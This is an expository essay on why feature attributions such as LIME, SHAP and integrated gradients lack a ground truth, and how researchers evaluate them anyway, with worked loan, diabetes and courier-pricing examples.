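# The missing ground truth for feature attributions, and how explanations are evaluated without it

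## What does a feature attribution claim about a single prediction?

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed to that prediction. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, an attribution might give income a score of −0.2 and existing debt −0.1, meaning that both counted against the applicant, income more heavily.

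Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such models understandable, have proposed dozens of ways to compute these scores. Two of the best known are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017. People want these scores for black boxes, models whose workings they cannot follow, either because a company keeps the internals secret or because the internals consist of millions of numbers. A doctor who has to act on a prediction, or an auditor looking for discrimination, wants to know what the prediction was based on, and an attribution offers an answer. It is hard to check whether that answer is correct, partly because it is hard to define what "correct" would mean.

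A model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns a number $f(x)$, such as the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. The features may be columns in a table of loan applications, words in a text, or pixels or patches in an image. The instance is the input whose prediction is being explained. An explainer is a method that takes the model and the instance and returns an attribution vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$. A positive $\phi_j$ means that feature $j$ raised the output, a negative $\phi_j$ means that it lowered the output, and zero means that it made no difference.

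Attributions of this kind are local explanations, because they concern a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, as the weights of a linear model do. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) defines a global explanation as one vector of scores for the entire dataset, whereas a local explanation can have a different vector for each instance. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a loan model relies heavily on business turnover for self-employed applicants but does not use it for salaried ones. A global ranking would put turnover near the top, but a correct attribution for a salaried applicant would give it zero.

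### How the main explainers compute their scores

A toy loan model makes the methods easier to compare. Its only inputs are the applicant's income and the version of the paper form used to apply, which is an odd thing for a lender to consider. For an applicant with a good income who used the old form, the model returns a 0.90 probability of repayment. A feature's contribution has to be measured against something, so most explainers use a baseline, a value that stands in for the feature when it counts as absent. Here the baseline is an average income and the current form. The model returns 0.50 with both features at baseline, 0.55 with the applicant's real income and the current form, and 0.80 with an average income and the old form.

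Leave-one-out occlusion is the simplest method. It replaces one feature with its baseline, runs the model again and records the drop:

$$\phi_j = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus j}),$$

where $x_{\setminus j}$ is the instance with feature $j$ replaced. Income gets 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 and the form gets 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. On images, the usual procedure slides a grey patch across the picture and records the drop at each position.

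The gradient needs no replacement at all. It is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, at the instance itself:

$$\phi_j = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}.$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied this idea to image classifiers, where a single backward pass through the network yields a score for every pixel. The method takes little compute, but a gradient describes only how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example where this is not enough. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient gives the feature a score of zero, although the feature alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

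Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the instance:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha.$$

In the flat-curve example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1, which is the whole rise it caused in the output.

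Both gradient methods require a model that one can differentiate, and access to its internals in order to do so. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, requires only the ability to run the model. It describes the instance as a set of components that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text, and produces many altered copies with random components switched off. It runs the model on each copy and then fits a simple linear model $g$ to the outputs, choosing the $g$ that minimises

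$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros recording which components it kept, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that grows as the copy gets closer to the original. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping how many components may receive a score. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. LIME fits a linear model in a small neighbourhood of a function that may be highly nonlinear. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the function is highly nonlinear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear approximation. The choice of components also limits what LIME can explain. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a property of the whole picture, which a list of present and absent patches cannot express.

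The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For a prediction, the features are the players. Start with every feature absent, bring in the real values one at a time, note how much the output changes at each step, and average over all possible orders. In the loan case income adds 0.05 if it enters first and 0.10 if it enters after the form, which averages to 0.075. The form adds 0.30 or 0.35, which averages to 0.325. In general, with $N$ the set of all $d$ features,

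$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before $j$. SHAP, the version that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, takes $v(S)$ to be the model's expected output for someone who knows only the features in $S$. Its starting point is therefore the average prediction and not the prediction for one chosen baseline input. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so practical versions rely on approximation. One of them, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with the weights chosen so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values.

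Several of these methods share a property that goes by the name of completeness, or local accuracy. The baseline output plus the scores equals the prediction:

$$f(x') + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j = f(x).$$

For SHAP, the average prediction replaces $f(x')$. The Shapley scores in the loan case add up correctly, since 0.50 + 0.075 + 0.325 = 0.90. Integrated gradients add up correctly in general, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Occlusion scores don't in this case, because they sum to 0.45 and the difference to be explained is 0.40. Plain gradients aren't guaranteed to add up correctly, and Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME with its usual settings isn't either. A linear model fitted to the four loan outputs with equal weights gives 0.8875 for the actual applicant instead of 0.90.

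Completeness is attractive when the output is a quantity that someone will want itemised, such as an insurance premium. But it is weak evidence that the scores are correct. If we swapped the two Shapley scores, so that income got 0.325 and the form 0.075, the sum would still be 0.90.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The bank would probably prefer the swapped version because it puts income first, and lenders expect income to matter while nobody expects the form to. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. They complain that many researchers test for one while claiming the other, or never say which they mean.

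To illustrate the harm, they describe a judge who sees a model's estimate that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning. They suggest that the worst case may be a convincing explanation that misdescribes the model. It gives the judge no reason for doubt, whereas a clumsy explanation might at least put the judge on guard.

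An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the model made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model processed the text. They admit the case is artificial, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right would have some of the same effect.

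Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation that is shorter than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg think that we will probably never find a perfectly faithful one. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. There is still no settled way to measure the degree of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers study using proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

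### Two things called ground truth

The form version got into the loan model by accident. Suppose that in the bank's records, income determined whether people repaid. For some years, staff kept using the old form for long-standing customers, who happened to earn well and nearly always repaid, and the training data included the version number. The model learned to use that number as a shortcut, which works well on past applications and will keep working until staff give the old form to a new customer.

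"Which features really matter?" now has two correct answers: income, which determines repayment in the data, and the form version, which mostly produced this model's 0.90. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the process that generated the data from how the model behaves, and notes that evaluations of explainers mostly target the model's behaviour. By that standard, the ground truth for an instance is the set of contributions the features actually made to the prediction, even if the model should not have used them. An explainer should therefore give the form version a high score, since giving it to income instead would describe sound lending practice but hide the model's defect.

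Ribeiro and colleagues found an example of this in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94 per cent of posts held back from training, which would tempt most people to trust it. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no bearing on either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. These counts make it easy to believe that the explanation was faithful, but they don't prove it, because they describe the data and not the classifier. Anyone grading the explanation by whether it picked out words about religion would have marked it down for scoring these words highly, which was probably the most accurate thing about it.

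Mixing up the two senses is easiest with images. In a common test, people draw a box around the object, and the test measures how much of the attribution falls inside. The box only shows where the object is. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also gave weight to the leaf. The leaf may well have helped the network recognise the butterfly, but the test would count those pixels as errors whether or not it did.

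### What a direct check would need

The bank can easily check its model's predictions by running the model on ten thousand old loans it has set aside and counting how often the output agrees with the repayment records. Checking attributions in the same way would require knowing, for each loan, the vector $g = (g_1, \dots, g_d)$ of each feature's true contribution to the model's output. Akhavan Rahnama describes this as the ideal, and distinguishes such vectors from the class labels that machine-learning researchers ordinarily call ground truth. A repayment record shows whether the prediction was right, but not how much each feature contributed to it.

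With a ground-truth attribution vector $g$, one could measure its distance from $\phi$, or count how many of the top five features the two share. But ordinary datasets contain no such vectors, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the methods and their assumptions, states that there is no ground-truth attribution to measure against. This has considerably affected how researchers support new methods. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of roughly 300 papers that proposed new explainers, of which one in three supported its method with anecdotes alone and one in seven ran a user study.

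This would matter less if explainers usually agreed. Rawal and colleagues show how badly they can differ with a neural network that predicts diabetes from a patient's medical measurements. They take one patient whom the network classed as diabetic and apply four explainers to that single prediction. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, a follow-up on telling apart models that predict almost alike, reprint the case with the patient's values. They include an age of 37, a glucose reading of 154, a body mass index (BMI) of 31.3 and a score of 0.338 on the "diabetes pedigree function", which summarises family history. The features that their captions single out are these:

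| Explainer | Pushed towards "diabetic" | Pushed towards "non-diabetic" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pedigree function | None singled out |
| SHAP | Glucose | BMI |
| LIME | Glucose, BMI | Insulin |
| Integrated gradients | Glucose, BMI | Blood pressure |

The explainers disagree about the direction of a feature's effect as well as the order of importance. In LIME and integrated gradients, the patient's weight counted towards the diagnosis, while in SHAP it counted against. The results differ partly because the explainers compute different quantities, but a doctor still has to decide which one to act on.

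None of the obvious ways to choose among the four attributions works. The patient's eventual diagnosis would show whether the network was right, but all four attributions are compatible with either outcome. Completeness can't decide between SHAP and integrated gradients, because both are built to satisfy it and they still give BMI opposite signs. Medical knowledge can't settle the choice either, because it describes diabetes rather than the network. Doctors use glucose to diagnose diabetes, and three of the four explainers give it a prominent place. But if the network relied on family history instead, much as the loan model relied on a form, the gradient's odd-looking answer would be the faithful one.

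## Why are the true importances said to be unavailable?

A direct way to choose among the four attributions for the diabetic patient would be to find out how much each measurement contributed to the network's output, and then see which explainer came closest. Many researchers think this is impossible, and they tend to give the same reason. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) ask whether popular explainers for image classifiers do better than random guessing. They write that there is no ground truth, because anyone who knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. They instead test an explainer by removing the pixels it ranks highest and retraining the network.

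The argument reappeared over the next few years in several papers, most of which went on to propose a new metric. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, ask how one could tell whether a metric for saliency maps (attributions drawn as heat maps over an image) measures what it should. A true test would need the correct maps, which are what the explanation methods are meant to estimate. They tried to produce correct maps using images generated from rules, but succeeded only for very simple models, and the results were a poor guide to what happened with more complex ones.

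Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, say that, strictly speaking, people cannot annotate the true explanation of a neural network. They object to benchmarks in which researchers paste an irrelevant object into each picture and expect a good explainer to score it zero. Those benchmarks assume that the network ignored the object, but a badly trained network might not have. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, call the reasoning of deep models "inaccessible" and suspect that a strictly accurate metric is a "unicorn" that nobody will ever find.

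Akhavan Rahnama makes the strongest claim, writing that his ideal of true importance scores for every instance leads to a contradiction. If we could extract such scores from a black box, he asks, why would we call it a black box or need explanations of it?

More recent papers mostly take the conclusion for granted. Schuster and Boge (2025), two philosophers of science, state in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that the ground-truth problem has no solution. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which is about heat maps for image classifiers, calls the ground truth on real data "fundamentally ill-defined". Miró-Nicolau and colleagues call it only challenging, because removing a feature from a real input means replacing it with something else, and the result may be unlike anything the model was trained on. They avoid this difficulty by using synthetic data. The claim therefore ranges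 from a logical contradiction to an engineering problem, and the difference matters because an engineering problem might be solved.

### The argument in premises

Akhavan Rahnama's version takes up only a few lines. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. To check an explainer directly on a model, one needs the true scores for that model's predictions.
2. If people can extract the true scores from a model, the model is not a black box.
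3. The models that people use explainers for are black boxes.
4. So nobody can extract the true scores from those models.
5. So nobody can check an explainer directly on those models.

The steps follow from one another. Premise 1 more or less defines a direct check, and premise 3 describes why people use explainers, so the argument depends mainly on whether premise 2 is true.

His rhetorical question also makes a second point, found in Hooker and colleagues, that nobody who had the true scores would need an explainer. That is correct, but it shows only that people who need an explainer don't have the scores yet, not that they couldn't get them. A hospital might compare a ten-minute test with a three-day laboratory culture on a few hundred patients, then use the quick test on everyone else. The culture would make the quick test redundant if it were fast and cheap, but it works as a standard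 even though it isn't. Similarly, if someone could work out the true scores for a hundred predictions with great effort, those scores would be enough to grade LIME and SHAP, and we would still want LIME or SHAP for the next million predictions.

Premise 2 also implies more than Akhavan Rahnama accepts. A successful explainer extracts the true scores from a black box. If that is impossible, explainers can succeed only by luck, and there is little point in working out how to evaluate them. He clearly doesn't believe this, since he spends most of his paper on how to evaluate them better. He also claims less than the word "contradiction" suggests. A real contradiction would mean that no true scores could be obtained, but immediately after using the word he infers only that there must be a limit to how fine-grained and accurate they can be. Later he describes direct evaluation as "challenging,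 if not impossible", although two sentences after that he calls it an "impossible task".

### Two kinds of black box

Premise 2 sounds plausible partly because "black box" can mean either secret or too complex to follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) separates these meanings. A company's secret scoring formula might be simple, while anyone can download the weights of an open neural network and still not understand how it works. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), a philosophical defence of explaining models after training, limits itself to open models so that complexity is the only obstacle.

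Ju and colleagues give two different accounts of why a model's reasoning is unavailable. At the start of their paper, they say researchers have to rely on indirect tests because the reasoning is "inaccessible". Near the end, they discuss attacks that fool an explainer by hiding a decoy inside the model, which takes over whenever the input looks altered. They reply that users can inspect the model and would then see the trick. They now say a deep model is a black box because its calculation is too complicated for people to understand, "not because its calculation process is inaccessible". The two passages are consistent if "inaccessible" in the first means "incomprehensible". But then the first passage doesn't show that researchers have to rely on indirect tests, because people can run a calculation they don't understand and measure things about it.

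Take secrecy first. Suppose the bank kept its loan model on a server, and outsiders could only submit applications and read off the probability. The exact Shapley values of 0.075 for income and 0.325 for the form came from four outputs, so an outsider could compute them with four queries and learn nothing about the internals. In general, with a fixed baseline and $d$ features, exact Shapley values need one run of the model for every subset of features:

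$$\text{number of runs} = 2^d.$$

An exact calculation takes 1,024 runs for ten features and a little over a million for twenty, which is manageable for a small model. SHAP's usual version takes more, since it averages over many possible values of the missing features for each subset. The images that Tomsett and colleagues used are only 32 by 32 pixels, but that makes 1,024 pixels, and $2^{1024}$ has 309 digits. For inputs of that size, researchers have to estimate the exact value from a sample of subsets, and the estimate tends to get closer as the sample grows. The obstacle is the amount of computation, and access to the weights would not remove it.

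Complexity doesn't support the premise either. Someone can have both loan scores and still not understand the loan model, because they can't tell what it would return for a different applicant or why the old form raises the output. A network with a hundred million parameters that gave the same four outputs would have the same two scores, and knowing them wouldn't make the network any easier to understand.

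So people can extract at least some candidates for the true scores from either kind of black box, and the model is still a black box afterward. A defender could respond by defining a "black box" as a model from which nobody can extract the true scores, whatever they are. That would make premise 2 true by definition, but premise 3 would then need a separate argument, because nobody has shown that neural networks are black boxes in that sense.

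### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin uses a related argument to reach a more radical conclusion, that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation completely faithful to the model would equal the model, so one could discard the model and keep the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong has reason to distrust it every time.

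For high-stakes decisions, she advises people to stop explaining black boxes and train models that people can read. She thinks such models are often just as accurate, or nearly so. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors as input, and she reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well.

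Rudin's advice may well be good, but her dilemma assumes that an explanation is a second model that imitates the first across many inputs. An attribution is a list of numbers about one prediction, so it can't equal the model. Even a perfectly correct attribution wouldn't make the model redundant, because the bank couldn't use the numbers 0.075 and 0.325 to decide its next application.

The dilemma also assumes that a completely faithful copy would be readable. Schuster and Boge, drawing on the philosopher Anders Søgaard, start from nearly the same observation but reach a different conclusion. The most faithful explanation is a complete description of the model, which nobody could take in, so anyone who explains a model has to trade accuracy against size. But an explanation can leave things out without being false. "The form contributed 0.325, by Shapley's averaging and against this baseline"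 is exactly true of the loan model, although it leaves out nearly everything else about it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* similarly argues that explanations can help scientists understand a phenomenon without capturing every detail of how the model behaves.

The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after taking age and criminal history into account. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. A fitted model can therefore use race to approximate what COMPAS does with age and criminal history. It might reproduce the outputs almost perfectly and still depend on a feature that COMPAS does not use. Running both models shows how often they agree, but a high rate of agreement does not establish which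 features the original used.

### Checking one explainer with another

Computing scores exactly doesn't establish which ones are the true importances, because different exact methods can give different scores. The diabetic patient's doctor could compute exact Shapley values for the network's prediction and use them as the answer key for all the other explainers, but would need a reason to choose Shapley values. In the loan model, occlusion gives 0.10 to income and 0.35 to the form, while Shapley gives 0.075 and 0.325. Each occlusion score is 0.025 higher, but whether occlusion overstates or Shapley understates depends on which method is the answer key. Both calculations are exact and use the same four outputs, so running the model again won't show which to use as the key.

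The part of the argument that holds up is that any procedure for supplying the true scores would itself be an explainer, and someone would first have to show that it was right. This is weaker than claiming a contradiction, because people can still compute many quantities from a black box, but they lack an independent standard for deciding which one is the true importance.

Zhang and colleagues say that people usually cannot obtain the ground truth, so they adopt the Shapley value as their standard because it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of desirable properties. They can't compute it exactly for images, so they estimate it by sampling. They average an explainer's scores over the pixels it scored highest and compare the result with the average estimated Shapley value of the same pixels, after putting both on a common scale. Averaging over many pixels cancels much of the sampling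 noise, so the comparison needs far fewer runs than an accurate value for every pixel would.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time, came closer to this standard than DeepSHAP, a fast method for approximating Shapley values. They take this as a sign that their metric isn't biased towards explainers based on Shapley values. I read it instead as a sign that DeepSHAP approximated those values badly.

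The metric still scores every explainer by how close its output is to the Shapley value, so an explainer that perfectly measured something else would score worse than one that matched the Shapley value.

A test like this can still show whether a method correctly calculates what it is meant to calculate. If a fast version of SHAP returned 0.2 for income where the exact SHAP value is 0.075, we would know it was wrong without having to settle what importance really is. But the exact value can't show whether SHAP values are the right thing to calculate. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a blog post about a critical workshop talk, explains why this offers little reassurance for large models. SHAP provably does the right thing for an additive model, whose output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. For a complex function with many features, each score is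 an average over billions of feature combinations, and the proof doesn't show whether that average means anything.

Ju and colleagues found the same circularity in tests that don't look like explainers. Researchers commonly grade an attribution for a text by altering the words with the highest scores and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. If the test deletes the words one at a time, it is doing the same thing as leave-one-out occlusion. An explainer would then do well by resembling occlusion, whether or not occlusion gives the right attributions.

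To find out how much this matters, they trained a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative and compared leave-one-out, here by deletion, with two other explainers. Marg swaps a word for alternatives, weighted by how likely a language model considers each of them. HEDGE scores a stretch of text by replacing the other words with blank padding. Ju and colleagues then graded all three with three versions of the same metric, which differ in how they alter the text. Higher is better in every column:

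| Explainer | Deleting words | Replacing words | Padding unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each explainer wins in the column that most resembles its own way of altering the text. A second metric, based on the area under the curve of the model's confidence, produced the same three winners. The comparison covers only one classifier and three explainers, and Ju and colleagues designed the padding test to suit HEDGE, which had come last on the other two. They did so to show that whoever chooses the test can choose the winner. This can happen without bad faith. The deletion test comes from the paper that introduced HEDGE.

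Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, describe the general problem as a chain. A model makes a prediction, an explainer explains it, and a metric grades the explanation. People can check the prediction but not the explanation, so they can't verify a grade computed from the explanation either. Adding another metric to grade the first lengthens the chain without solving this problem. In one of their examples, two metrics that both aim to measure faithfulness grade three explainers on a digit-recognition network. The plain gradient ranks first on one metric and last on the other.

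### How other fields check an instrument without a standard

Physicists once had the same trouble with thermometers. To check a thermometer, they needed objects of known temperature, but they could only learn those temperatures by using a thermometer. Different fluids also expand at different rates as they warm, so thermometers containing different fluids can agree at two fixed points and disagree in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

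Chang answers that nobody found, or needed, a starting point outside the circle. People began with crude ways of ordering things from hot to cold. They built instruments that roughly matched that order, used the instruments to correct it, and used the more precise readings to test theories, which helped them build better instruments. Evidence limited their choices along the way. For example, when physicists settled on the expansion of air as their standard in the mid-nineteenth century, they relied on detailed experiments comparing how reproducible the readings of different fluids were (Tal 2013, *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*).

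Psychologists can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they check whether different procedures for measuring the same attribute give consistent results. They also distinguish a test's reliability (how consistent its results are) from its validity (whether it measures the right thing). Tomsett and colleagues applied this distinction to explanation metrics, treating the explainers as a battery of psychological tests and the images as the raters who administer them. They asked whether a metric ranked the explainers in a similar order from one image to the next, and whether different metrics agreed about the same explainer. On a network that classified small colour photographs with 86 per cent accuracy, they found that the metrics could be unreliable and didn't measure the same underlying notion of faithfulness. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of the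 same tests.

Such tests can rule a metric out, because a metric that gives inconsistent results can't be valid, but passing them doesn't show that a metric is valid. Consistency is easy to achieve. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an explainer that gives every pixel the same score is useless, yet it satisfies several of the axioms that researchers have proposed for explainers.

Schuster and Boge apply this kind of reasoning to the explanations themselves. They start from the biologist Richard Levins's remark that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". If several methods with different weaknesses give the same answer, the answer probably doesn't come from the weakness of any one of them. Schuster and Boge require each explainer to give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases. They also require different explainers to agree about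 the same case, but not about everything, because methods can agree simply by being insensitive. They cite an experiment in which saliency maps for trained networks looked strikingly like the maps for untrained networks with random weights. Such maps could agree with each other perfectly without showing anything about what the network had learned.

Agreement between a mercury thermometer and a gas thermometer is impressive because they work on different principles. But LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on the same kind of regression, so if the altered copies of the instance cause an error in one, they will probably cause one in the other. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. SHAP and integrated gradients disagreed about the diabetic patient's BMI, but both may have done their own calculations correctly. Schuster and Boge also concede that their proposal is purely conceptual. They say researchers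 would need benchmarks with known correct explanations to learn how strongly agreement goes with correctness, so the lack of ground truth is a problem here too.

*Statistics and explainability* (2024) argues that researchers lack a ground truth partly because they lack a clear definition of an explanation, and if the quantity is ambiguous, nobody can say whether a method has returned the right value. Tal recounts a similar argument about thermometers by the physicist Ernst Mach. Mach held that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose a standard fluid, because before then "equal intervals of temperature" has no definite meaning.

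This is a different complaint from the one Hooker and colleagues made. A hidden quantity has a value that we don't know, while an undefined one has no value until we choose a definition. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* conflates the two when it calls the ground truth ill-defined because nobody knows the network's internal logic beforehand. Better tools for looking inside networks might reveal that logic, but they wouldn't settle whether to remove one feature at a time or to average over every order, which is the only difference between occlusion and Shapley in the loan model.

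## Would a fully understood model have one true attribution?

Suppose a courier charges 2 dollars per pound plus 1 dollar per cubic foot, and only takes boxes with a square base. With $x_1$ for the weight in pounds, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ for the height and the side of the base in feet, the price is

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2x_3^2.$$

This model isn't a black box in either sense, since anyone can read it and work out a price by hand. A one-pound parcel that measures a foot in every direction costs 3 dollars, and the customer might ask how much of that comes from the weight, the height and the side. With a baseline of zero for every feature, which amounts to sending nothing and paying nothing, five ways of scoring the features give these answers:

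| Method | Weight | Height | Side | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Adding each feature alone | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3 |

Occlusion starts from the full parcel and sets one feature to zero. Setting either the height or the side to zero leaves the box with no volume, so the price falls by a dollar in both cases. Adding each feature alone starts with both at zero, and the volume stays zero when only one is added, so both get zero. For the Shapley value, whichever dimension is added last contributes the whole dollar. Each comes last in half of the orders, so each gets half a dollar. Integrated gradients increase both dimensions from zero at the same rate. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the price has a slope of $\alpha^2$ in the height and $2\alpha^2$ in the side,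 and these integrate to 1/3 and 2/3.

All five methods give the weight 2 dollars, because it has a term of its own. They differ only over the dollar for volume, which is an interaction, a joint effect of several features that is not the sum of their separate effects. The formula determines that height and side together add a dollar, but not how to divide it. That requires a definition of "contribution", which no further fact about the formula would supply. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey similarly call the question of which of two explanations is correct "usually ill-posed".

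Even the agreement about weight is partly luck. For a three-pound parcel, the gradient still assigns 2 to weight, while the other four methods assign 6. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, point out that for linear models in general, gradients return the model's coefficients, while occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients return the coefficients multiplied by the feature values. Both numbers are correct, since two dollars is the rate per pound and six dollars is what the weight added to the bill.

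Integrated gradients give the side a larger share of the dollar than the height because the side is squared in the formula, but that exponent depends on how the courier recorded the measurements. If the database held the area of the base instead of its side, the formula would be height times area, and integrated gradients would give each of them 1/2, for the same parcel at the same price. The Shapley value would stay the same, because it depends only on which features are present. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, use the exponent to argue for integrated gradients. In their example, $x_1^{100}x_2$ with both features at 2 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give $x_1$ a share of 100/101, while the Shapley value splits the output equally, which they call naive. Their argument also relies on how someone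 happened to record the features.

### Compared with what?

Shapley values with a baseline of zero explain why this parcel costs more than sending nothing. Someone who has already decided to send a box of this size might prefer to know why it costs more than the same box empty. The baseline is then (0, 1, 1), which costs 1 dollar, and the difference to explain is 2 dollars. The parcel's height and side equal their baseline values, so including them never changes the price, and the Shapley values are (2, 0, 0).

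If the baseline is instead an empty box twice as tall, which costs 2 dollars, the weight still gets 2, but the height gets −1 because the real parcel is shorter, which lowers its price. The height's attribution has now been 1/2, 0 and −1 for the same parcel, with the same formula and explainer. The baseline alone can therefore cause a change of sign like the one between SHAP and integrated gradients for the diabetic patient's BMI.

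Occlusion and integrated gradients agree with the Shapley value for both new baselines, because at most one of the two dimensions changes, so there is no interaction to divide between them. The gradient doesn't use a baseline, so it stays at (2, 1, 2).

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, see the baseline as a useful way to fit an explanation to its purpose. An applicant refused a loan can earn a missing diploma but can't change her age. If the baseline copies her age, age gets a score of zero and the explanation covers only what she can change. This is sensible, but the zero doesn't show that the model ignored her age. Similarly, if the baseline for a photograph is a black image, integrated gradients give every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network recognised an animal by its black stripes.

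Sundararajan and Najmi accept that sometimes no baseline is more compelling than the others. For such cases they suggest drawing many baselines at random and averaging the scores. This avoids relying on a single arbitrary baseline, but someone still has to choose the distribution. The result then explains how the instance differs from a typical case in that distribution.

### True to the model or true to the data

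SHAP also averages over possible values of the absent features, and there are two common ways of choosing those values. They correspond to two value functions:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Here $X$ is a random record from the data, and $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. The conditional version fills in the absent features using only records that share the known values, while the marginal version uses all records. In the loan example, suppose we know only that the applicant used the old form. The conditional version fills in incomes from people who used the old form, who mostly earned well, while the marginal version fills in incomes from everyone. The two versions give the same Shapley values when the features are independent, but can give very different ones when features are correlated.

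Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the marginal version with a small example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. In the data, both features are 0 half of the time and both are 1 the other half. For the instance (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to divide between the features. The marginal version gives all of it to $x_1$. In the conditional version, learning that $x_2$ is 1 reveals that $x_1$ is 1, so the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1. Each feature therefore gets 1/4, even though the model ignores $x_2$.

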